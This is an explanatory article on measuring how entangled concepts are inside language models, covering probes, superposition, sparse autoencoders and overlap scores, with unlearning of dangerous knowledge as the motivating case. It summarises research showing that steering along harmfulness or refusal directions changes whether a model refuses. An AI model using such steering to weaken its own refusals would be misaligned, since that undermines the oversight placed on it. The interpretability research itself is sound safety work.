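# Measuring how entangled a safety-relevant concept is with other model representations

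## What it means for concepts to be entangled

Two concepts in a language model are entangled to the extent that changing one unavoidably changes the other. This matters to AI safety because developers want to alter specific things in trained models, such as the disposition to refuse a request or knowledge of dangerous biology, and to know in advance what else will change.

Suppose a developer wants a model that knows a lot of biology to lose the knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen, but keep what a student, a nurse or a vaccine researcher would ask about. Deleting a list of dangerous facts may not be enough. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose, and can rebuild a deleted capability from the benign knowledge that remains. Deleting all related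 knowledge isn't a solution either. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of removing all high-school chemistry, which would probably be overbroad.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model without losing useful knowledge is difficult partly because some facts are equally useful to a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory. No technique can delete such a fact for only the weapons laboratory. The rest of the difficulty comes from how the model happens to store what it knows, which can be measured.

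### Activations, directions and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses small models with 16 layers and 1,024 numbers in each activation. Most methods for measuring entanglement treat an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number, so 1,024 dimensions in these models.

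In this literature, a concept is a property of the input or output that a model represents and that people can label, such as sentiment or biology. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Moving an activation along that direction should strengthen the concept in the model's behaviour, and the activation's projection on the direction should show how strongly the concept is present. This projection, called the concept's readout, is the dot product of the activation and the direction scaled to length 1. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

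A common way to find a concept's direction is to subtract one mean activation from another. To find a direction for truth in *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models simple true and false statements about which country a city is in, and recorded the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. They then subtracted the mean activation for the false statements from the mean for the true ones. Whatever varies equally in both groups, such as the name of the city, tends to cancel, leaving the difference between true and false statements.

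In the biology case, the developer could take the mean activation on virology papers and subtract either the mean on history articles or the mean on general biology. The first difference would point towards biology as a whole and the second towards something much narrower, so the choice of contrast determines much of what "the concept" is.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a concept from activations. Marks and Tegmark turned their difference of means into a probe by projecting each activation onto it and converting the result into a probability. They preferred this to logistic regression, a common way of training a probe, because logistic regression can miss the truth direction when truth is entangled with another feature. If the other feature varies independently of truth in the data, but its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts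 the probe away from that feature to separate the examples better. The difference of means is not tilted by the other feature in this way. When Marks and Tegmark intervened on the models, the difference-of-means directions also had more effect on the output than those from logistic regression.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The information may have no effect on later layers, or the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the concept, as word frequency does with part of speech.

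### Three senses of entanglement

The word covers three different facts about a pair of concepts, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Two concepts are statistically associated when they tend to occur together in the data. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of their city statements and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. When they inserted "not" into each statement, the correlation became −0.63, since the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". If the true statements are also the probable ones, the difference-of-means direction mixes truth with probability. Training on plain and negated statements together largely cancels the probability component.

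Two concepts are representationally entangled when they share directions, subspaces or weights inside the model. Wybitul and colleagues also count shared processing pathways. One likely source of this entanglement is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal.

Two concepts are causally entangled if changing one changes the model's behaviour on the other, so detecting this entanglement requires an intervention. *Stories in Space* (2026), an experiment on how a model's reading of a story develops, found that pushing the activations towards sadness also changed the extent to which the model judged anger to be present.

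Harmfulness and refusal are entangled in one sense but not in another. Safety training links them by teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, but *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a separate direction for each. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting after the instruction, cluster by whether the model will refuse. Subtracting one cluster's centre from the other's at each position gives the two directions.

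*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested the two directions by appending a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The unchanged answers are weaker evidence than the changed ones. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, the researchers explained that the refusal direction mainly promotes the tokens models use to refuse, which in this test included "No", so the model might have kept answering "No" even if its judgement of harm had changed. The causal link is also asymmetric, because steering along harmfulness makes the model refuse harmless requests, while steering along refusal seems to leave its assessment of harm unchanged.

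*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows the opposite case, in which concepts look separate but still move together. The researchers generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features responded to only one concept. Yet when the researchers turned up the feature that best matched a concept, probes at the final layer registered changes in many of the other concepts. With the basic type of autoencoder in Gemma-2-2B, the intended concept moved on average about a quarter as far as the unrelated concepts combined. With the best combination of model and autoencoder, it moved 0.84 times as far.

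Mueller and colleagues also varied the correlation between two of the properties in the autoencoders' training sentences from 0.1 to 0.9, and the pattern of side effects looked much the same. The experiment covered only four concepts in artificial sentences, and the language models themselves stayed fixed, so association in a model's own training data could still matter. The result does show that a feature can detect one concept cleanly and still be a poor means of controlling it. This may be because the features that detect a concept in the input are largely different from those that control it in the output.

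### A worked example with two directions

Simple arithmetic shows how shared directions could produce side effects. Let *a* and *b* be the directions of two concepts, each of length 1. Their overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the overlap is 0.3. This is large for a space with 1,024 dimensions, where two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.03.

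Adding 4 units of *a* to an activation raises the readout of *a* by 4, but it also raises the readout of *b* by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. Applied to *b* itself, ablating *a* leaves *b* − 0.3*a*, whose length is √(1 − 0.3²) = √0.91, or about 0.95. The second concept keeps about 95% of its length. The side effect of adding grows in proportion to the overlap, whereas the loss from ablating grows roughly with its square, so small overlaps cost little when the aim is removal:

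| Cosine between *a* and *b* | Shift in *b* after adding 4 units of *a* | Length of *b* left after ablating *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 0.12 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 60% |

The effect of ablating *a* on the readout for *b* depends on the activation. An activation made of 4 units of *a* and 1 unit of *b* has a readout of 2.2 for *b*, of which *a* contributes 1.2. Ablating *a* lowers the readout to 0.91. Of that 1.29 drop, 1.2 comes from removing *a*'s contribution and only 0.09 is a loss of *b*. However, a later layer that relied on the full 2.2 may still behave differently.

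*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats the general case. If an intervention turns activation *h* into *x*, the change along any other direction *f* is the projection of *x* − *h* on *f*. The paper defines collateral damage as the mean squared change over all directions the intervention was not meant to affect. Directions in real models are unevenly spread, so steering towards a region with many directions disturbs many concepts at once. In the paper's steering experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as collateral damage rose, with correlations below −0.9.

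The arithmetic describes one layer, and the layers above it may not respond in proportion. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. In the larger of two models, gentle steering with a concept's vector moved that concept in the expected direction for 48 of 53 concepts. Strongly subtracting a concept's vector should therefore have lowered that concept's readout in the text the model then wrote. Instead, the readouts of all the concepts rose, those of closely related concepts by 25 to 143 standard deviations. Some of this rise probably reflects text that had broken down, because equally strong steering in the positive direction produced text in which 94% of the words were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore".

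The cosine between *a* and *b* is also symmetric, but even at ordinary steering strengths, the effect of steering with *a* on *b*'s behaviour often differs from the effect of steering with *b* on *a*'s behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found that steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs of behaviours with a significant effect both ways, between 18% and 26% had effects with opposite signs, and no single number for the overlap of two directions can correctly predict both effects in such a pair.

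### Interventions, and what a measure has to predict

Three kinds of intervention have side effects relevant to entanglement. Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a concept direction as it runs. Ablation is the form of steering that removes this direction. Concept erasure transforms a model's representations so that a concept can no longer be read from them. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights to remove chosen knowledge. Examples in a forget set define that knowledge, and a retain set represents what the model should keep.

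A useful measure of entanglement has to predict the side effects of an intervention. Wybitul and colleagues hold interpretability research in general to this standard, and applied it to biology by checking whether unlearning the subject has smaller side effects in models that store it more separately. Barez, Fu and colleagues argue that entangled knowledge makes the effects of unlearning hard to foresee, and they also call for models that estimate how a modification will spread through a network.

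The alternative is to intervene and measure what changes, which takes a lot of compute and easily misses effects. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 generated texts per model to measure how steering each of up to 52 behaviours affected a list of 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. Overlap between directions, the obvious predictor to compute beforehand, explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects, and a low cosine with the refusal direction was no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged. A forecast that also estimated how the effect of steering propagates through the layers between the intervention and the readout did better. It used at most about 2,000 unsteered texts per model. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction of change right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50%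 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

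## Why networks store many concepts in shared directions

A space with 1,024 dimensions can have at most 1,024 directions that are all at right angles to each other. A language model with activations of that size probably benefits from representing far more concepts, potentially including every well-known person, place and chemical. If it represents each concept as a direction, some of the directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and it would entangle unrelated concepts because they share a limited space. In research on superposition, a feature is any single property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it.

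### A small network that shares its dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave what they believed was the first unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network, although earlier work had proposed the idea. They trained tiny networks on invented data, so they knew every feature in advance. The set-up works as follows:

1. Each input *x* is a list of *m* numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. If the probability of zero is high, the features are sparse.
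2. The network multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* to get a shorter list, *h* = *Wx*, with only *d* numbers. Column *Wᵢ* of the matrix is the direction that stores feature *i*, so *h* is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its value.
3. The network estimates the input from *h* by computing ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*). Multiplying by *Wᵀ* gives the readout along each feature's direction, *b* is a learned offset for each feature, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.
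4. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared error of the estimate, with more weight on the features that the researchers made more important.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other 15. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first by putting less important features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A network without the ReLU never stored more than five features, however rare they were.

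A network can store two features in one dimension with little error if both features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example in which each feature is independently present, with value 1, in a fraction *p* of inputs. The network could store one feature perfectly and always output zero for the other, which gives an average squared error of *p*. It could instead store one feature as +1 and the other as −1. When only one is present, the ReLU removes the negative readout for the absent feature, and both estimates are right. When both are present, they cancel out and both estimates are wrong, so the average error is 2*p*². Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

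These two features are unrelated in the data but completely entangled in the network. Ablating either feature's direction also deletes the other, and steering towards one steers away from the other.

In this example, with *p* at 5%, the ReLU readout explains about 95% of the variation in each feature. The best linear readout explains only half, and that share does not improve as the features become rarer. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent, because a nonlinear layer may still read it.

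### Interference and the room each feature gets

The interference between two features is the dot product of their directions, *Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*. For directions of length 1, this is the overlap from the earlier worked example, where adding one concept shifted the readout of the other.

In the toy model, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is present, because the ReLU removes it. A slightly negative offset *b* also removes small positive interference, but it lowers the readouts of features that are present. Training balances the benefit of storing another feature against the interference it adds.

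Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets with a quantity they called its dimensionality:

*Dᵢ* = |*Wᵢ*|² / Σⱼ (*Ŵᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)²

Here *Ŵᵢ* is *Wᵢ* scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including *i*. The numerator is large if the network represents the feature strongly. The denominator grows as other features overlap more with its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has a dimensionality of 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

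Suppose five features of length 1 point to the corners of a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Each feature has two neighbours at 72°, with a cosine of 0.309, and two more distant features at 144°, with a cosine of −0.809. The squared cosines are 0.0955 and 0.6545. The denominator is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.0955 + 2 × 0.6545 = 2.5, and the dimensionality of each feature is 1/2.5 = 0.4. Together, the five features use 5 × 0.4 = 2 dimensions, which is both of the available dimensions. In general, the dimensionalities of all the features cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

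When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Groups of features often lay in subspaces at right angles to each other, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its group. The researchers suspected that this regularity was partly specific to their model. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022), which has a different objective, tends to form one large block of overlapping features instead. The arrangement would matter to anyone changing a concept, because ablating a feature in a small group badly damages a few unrelated features, while ablating one in a large block spreads the same total damage thinly over many.

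### How small overlaps add up

For *m* feature directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions, each direction's total overlap is the sum of its squared cosines with all *m* directions, including itself. The average total is at least *m*/*d*, a minimum that depends only on the number of features and dimensions.

The proof uses the *m* × *m* table of dot products between all pairs of directions. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to *m*. At most *d* of them can be nonzero, because the directions span at most *d* dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the *d* eigenvalues are equal, at *m*/*d* each. The squared entries therefore add up to at least *d* × (*m*/*d*)² = *m*²/*d*, an average of at least *m*/*d* per direction. The pentagon, with five directions in two dimensions, reaches this minimum of 5/2 = 2.5.

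With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosines between one feature's direction and all the feature directions must sum to at least about 24.4 on average. Each direction's cosine with itself contributes 1, leaving 23.4 for the other 99,999 features, or a typical (root-mean-square) cosine of 0.0153 with each. Random directions in this space have a typical cosine of 0.0156, so even the best arrangement barely reduces the average overlap, and training can mostly change only which features overlap.

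Ablating one of these directions removes only about 0.02% of the squared length of a typical other feature, but the total loss across all the others equals the squared length of more than 23 features.

Sparsity lets a network tolerate this much overlap because the interference on a readout depends on how many features are present at once. If every other feature were present with strength 1 and a random sign, the interference on a single readout would have a typical size of √23.4, or about 4.8, and would drown out a signal of 1. If only 100 other features were present, the typical size would be 0.15, which a small negative offset could largely remove.

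The protection holds only when few features are present in an input or their interference mostly cancels. Elhage and colleagues constructed small input changes that activated many features whose interference all pushed one readout the same way. Shi and colleagues report that, as superposition formed, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes. Steering could also break the conditions that keep interference small, since it can push activations further along a direction than ordinary text does.

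Real concepts also tend to occur together, unlike the independent features in these calculations. Features that rarely occur together can share a dimension with little interference by pointing in opposite directions. When features often occur together, the network may need to keep them apart, or it may align them so that each helps reconstruct the other. Prieto and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found clusters of aligned features in toy networks trained on correlated data. If language models do the same, vaccine research and pathogen research could share directions because each helps reconstruct the other, and a larger model would not necessarily separate them.

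### What later work found

Later theory supports the link between sparsity and sharing. According to Shi and colleagues, Scherlis and colleagues solved their version of the toy model exactly. In that model, features of moderate importance share dimensions if their values have heavier tails than a normal distribution, as when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. If the tails are lighter, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

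It is less clear whether networks also learn to compute with the features they store in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that calculated the absolute values of more features than it had hidden neurons. Braun and colleagues (2025) reported a network with 50 neurons that seemed to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, judging by its error, which was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the task also contained an unintended linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed it.

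Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixture. When they trained the network on squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the others. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, led it to spread each feature over five to seven neurons and handle all of them, though it somewhat underestimated their values. The training loss can therefore affect whether a network computes in superposition.

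Interference also arises in a network's weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider it a central obstacle to explaining how a whole model works, as opposed to how it behaves on one example.

### Neurons that respond to several concepts

Researchers originally proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the model's behaviour on each concept. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so counting them does not measure it.

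A neuron can also respond to several features whose directions do not overlap. Suppose that two features have directions at right angles, each matching one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain at right angles, so a linear readout can still separate the features perfectly. Chance in training may also cause neurons to respond to several features. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights still sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and pressure towards sparse activity, or noise, kept them there.

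People also find patterns in neurons too easily. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed annotators sets of the sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions. They found one in 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences.

A neuron may also appear to represent several concepts because it responds to a word regardless of its meaning. For example, a neuron that is active for "bank" in sentences about both lending and rivers may only detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 nouns and verbs from a collection of texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They compared neuron activations for four kinds of sentence pair: the same word in the same sense, the same word in different senses,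 synonyms, and unrelated words.

In all nine models they tested, with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, the same word in two senses produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa summarised the difference as a ratio:

*R* = (same word, two senses − synonyms) / (same word, same sense − unrelated words)

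A ratio above 0 means a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning, and a ratio of 1 means the word accounts for all of the overlap. In GPT-2, the ratio was 0.71 in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. It was 0.74 in the first layer and fell to 0.29 in the last. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the token embeddings and to weaken as later layers separate the word's senses.

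These ratios do not measure what share of polysemantic neurons are really word detectors. Ait Hou and Hwa found that when two inputs activated the same supposedly polysemantic neuron, they shared a word about 57% of the time. All the inputs contained ambiguous words, so the figure would be lower for ordinary text. When they corrected the usual polysemanticity score for word identity, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 were no longer classed as polysemantic. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word, and they do not deny that genuine superposition exists.

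Overlap from a shared word can still cause side effects, because editing a neuron that detects "bank" affects both senses of the word. When Ait Hou and Hwa restricted knowledge edits to neurons that distinguish the senses, the selectivity score rose slightly, from 0.519 to 0.540.

### Trying to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders

If a model stores sparse features in overlapping directions, it may be possible to recover the features from its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this by turning an activation *h* into a long list of strengths, *z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*), most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as *Dz* + *c*, where each column of *D* is a direction in the SAE's dictionary and *c* is a constant offset. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the strengths in *z*. The penalty encourages the SAE to rebuild each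 activation from a few directions, ideally the ones the model uses.

One of these dictionaries, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, had 34 million features, of which about 12 million were ever active. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a feature from this work that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers increase the feature's activation, the model talks about the bridge.

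Some SAE features are less convincing, and Shi and colleagues list several ways SAEs fail. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. The narrower features may be real, but the training objective can favour splitting even when they are not. Makelov and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with data containing only two clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower total of error and penalty than the best two-feature dictionary. In GPT-2 small, they found a single yes-or-no property spread over at least ten SAE features. A developer who ablated one SAE feature for a dangerous subject might therefore leave most of the model's representation of that subject intact.

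Absorption is a failure in which a general feature doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". On "short", an accurate SAE would activate both, each with strength 1, for a total sparsity penalty of 2. If the SAE instead adds the S direction to its feature for "short", it can leave the S feature off. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty is only 1.

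Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this case in Gemma-2-2B. An SAE feature for words starting with S did not activate on "short", and a feature for "short" had taken over its role. Ablating the "short" feature lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6 points, while every other SAE feature had an effect smaller than 0.5. Across many SAEs, they measured average absorption rates of up to about 35% on this spelling task. The Matryoshka SAE, a newer design that trains nested dictionaries, cut the rate from 0.49 to 0.05 in a separate comparison. Absorption can happen even when the true directions are at right angles, so it results from the penalty and is not evidence of superposition. It is a particular risk for safety because a feature that seems to represent dangerous pathogens could fail to activate on the one pathogen that has its own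 feature.

SAEs also leave part of every activation unexplained. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. For Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) extrapolated beyond the dictionary sizes they measured and estimated that the unexplained share would level off at about 19% as dictionaries grew. Some of this residue can be predicted from the activation itself, so it is not all noise. Marks and colleagues (2025) found that removing it from the main stream of activations severely disrupted the model. The SAE's features will not show any changes that an intervention makes to the residue.

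A good reconstruction doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the directions, while another type recovered 99.9% of them. On activations from real models, SAEs whose directions stayed at or near their random starting values scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Some tests that edit a model's behaviour do distinguish trained SAEs from random ones, so the result mainly casts doubt on particular scores.

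SAEs have the same problem with word identity as neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa found that between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active on an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses. Making the dictionary four times as large hardly changed this. One feature in GPT-2 responded about equally to both senses of 232 words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs, but its automatically generated label was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale".

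### Why superposition in large models is still a hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues could count the features in the toy model because they had invented them. No one has a complete list of the features in a language model, and SAEs cannot provide one because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. To demonstrate superposition directly, researchers would need to name more features than a layer has dimensions and show that a single decoder can read all of them from the layer's activations. Shi and colleagues found no report of such a count for any trained network they surveyed.

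Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found indirect evidence of superposition in the early layers of language models, where some neurons each responded to many unrelated word combinations. For one compound word, adding up the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other combinations they tested. Superposition would produce this pattern, but they did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

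Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted from a toy model that, if interference causes a language model's loss, the loss should fall in proportion to 1/width, an exponent of 1. They measured an exponent of 0.91 in openly available models. However, they treated each token as a feature and examined geometry only in the final step, which turns activations into predictions, so the match does not establish what happens in the layers where developers usually intervene.

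The count also depends on how researchers define a feature. Some models represent the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, and researchers disagree about whether this is a single two-dimensional feature or several correlated features with one direction each. They can still measure how much two particular concepts overlap without a full list of features or an explanation of why the concepts overlap.

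## Scores computed from activations alone

Several entanglement scores need only a model's activations on different texts. They measure representational entanglement, and some also respond to statistical association in the text. Whether they predict the side effects of steering or unlearning has to be tested separately.

### Cosine similarity and the choice of inner product

Cosine similarity is the overlap from the earlier worked example with two directions. For directions *u* and *v* of any length, it is:

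cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

For the directions (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96.

The dot product is one example of an inner product, a rule that defines lengths and angles in a space. Other inner products give other cosines, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training a language model does not single out any one inner product. In its last step, a model takes the dot product of its final activation with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and these dot products determine the probabilities of the tokens. Suppose someone multiplies every output vector by an invertible matrix *A* and every final activation by the inverse of *Aᵀ*. The two changes cancel, so the model's predictions stay the same, but the angles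 between output vectors can change. For example, if *A* adds the second coordinate to the first, the output vector (1, 0) stays the same and (0, 1) becomes (1, 1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.71.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. An ordinary cosine is meaningful if only rotated or uniformly rescaled copies of a representation count as the same, but not if unevenly stretched copies count too.

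A common remedy is whitening, which rescales the space so that a reference set of vectors varies equally in every direction. After whitening, the dot product of *u* and *v* becomes *uᵀC⁻¹v*, where *C* is the covariance matrix of the reference set. Suppose the reference vectors have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 3/5 = 0.6, but only because both lean towards the first axis, where the reference vectors vary most. Whitening halves the first coordinate, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0.

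Park and colleagues wanted an inner product that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of the two, but a change from English to French is not separable from a change from English to Russian. A causal inner product puts separable concepts at right angles. To find one, they assumed that the values of separable concepts are nearly independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leaves a family of possible inner products with one free number per dimension. They had no principle for choosing among them and used *C⁻¹*, where *C* is the covariance of the model's output vectors, which makes their causal inner product a form of whitening.

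Under the causal inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2-7B were nearly at right angles. The exceptions were mainly groups of related concepts, such as verb forms. Each concept's direction came from pairs of words such as "actor" and "actress". The ordinary dot product gave similar results, with some odd errors. The direction from common words to rare ones overlapped with many unrelated concepts, while the direction from English to French hardly overlapped with the one from French to German. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect meaning at all, but the causal one still did. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* suggests that ordinary cosines work as well as they do because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards solutions in which independent concepts are almost at right angles.

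A right angle is weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this paper and a related one on categories and hierarchies, reports that the right angles between concepts occur practically everywhere, including where they should not. This is expected because even random directions are almost at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. A high cosine is more informative because it is unlikely to arise by chance.

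The cosine also depends on how the researcher found the directions. In Park and colleagues' example, if French text is disproportionately about men, a probe for French can tilt towards the gender direction. Directions from matched word pairs avoid this problem, but they exist only for concepts that single words can express. Park and colleagues studied only the final step of the model, so their argument does not establish which inner product suits the intermediate layers, where developers usually steer.

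### Subspace overlap

A single direction may not be enough to describe a behaviour such as refusal. Subspace overlap therefore compares two sets of directions. The smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other is the first principal angle, *θ₁*. The second, *θ₂*, is the smallest angle among the directions at right angles to the pair already chosen, and so on. For two subspaces with *k* dimensions each, the overlap is the average squared cosine:

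overlap = (cos² *θ₁* + … + cos² *θₖ*) / *k*

A researcher can compute the overlap without finding the angles. If the columns of *A* form an orthonormal basis for one subspace and the columns of *B* form one for the other, the overlap is the sum of the squared entries of *AᵀB*, divided by *k*.

Suppose one plane contains the first and second axes of a space, and another contains the first and third. They share the first axis, so *θ₁* is 0° and *θ₂* is 90°. The overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

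Subspaces that overlap in different ways can have the same average. Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise orthogonal score 0.5, and so do two planes in four dimensions whose principal angles are both 45°, because cos² 45° is 0.5. If the planes share an axis, ablating the first plane removes that axis from the second and leaves its other direction intact. If both angles are 45°, ablating the first plane shortens every vector in the second to about 71% of its length.

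Two random *k*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space have an average overlap of *k*/*d*. Each of the *k*² entries of *AᵀB* is the dot product of two random unit vectors, and its square averages 1/*d*. The squared entries therefore sum to *k*²/*d* on average, and dividing by *k* gives *k*/*d*. For planes (*k* = 2) in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.0005.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, used this score to compare five kinds of request that a model might refuse: harmful, deceptive, sexual, copyright-infringing and against policy. They had 100 requests of each kind and wrote two versions of each, one telling the model to comply and one telling it to follow safety policies strictly and refuse if the request is disallowed. They then did the following for each kind of request:

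1. They subtracted the last-token activation for the refusing version from the one for the complying version, or the reverse, always in the same order.
2. They subtracted the average of these differences from each of them.
3. They took the two directions along which the results varied most, using principal component analysis.

Because of the second step, the subspace describes how the differences vary from one request to another. It may leave out the average difference, which is the concept direction that many steering methods use. Two of these subspaces can therefore have low overlap even if the corresponding difference-of-means directions have a high cosine similarity.

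Estimation error also lowers the score. Sharma and colleagues refitted their subspaces to resampled requests to test their stability, and the average overlap was 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. These values are hundreds of times higher than chance but well below 1. Two kinds of request that shared exactly the same subspace might therefore score far below 1 in this experiment, so the overlap between kinds is hard to interpret without the stability figures.

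### Removing the decision that behaviours share

Different reasons for refusing lead to the same decision, so their subspaces may overlap only because each contains a component for that decision. Residualisation removes this shared component before the overlap is measured. Suppose the subspaces for refusing copyright requests and sexual content requests both contain the first axis, which represents the decision to refuse, and each has one further axis of its own. These are the two planes from the earlier example, with an overlap of 0.5. Removing the first axis leaves two lines at right angles, and the overlap falls to 0.

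Sharma and colleagues had to estimate the decision axis because real models don't have a labelled one. They gave the model a neutral version of each request and recorded its decision margin, the log-probability of answering "REFUSE" minus that of answering "COMPLY". They then pooled the activation differences for all five kinds of request, found the principal components, and kept the two whose values correlated most strongly with the margin. They removed the part of every activation difference that lay along these two components and recomputed the subspaces.

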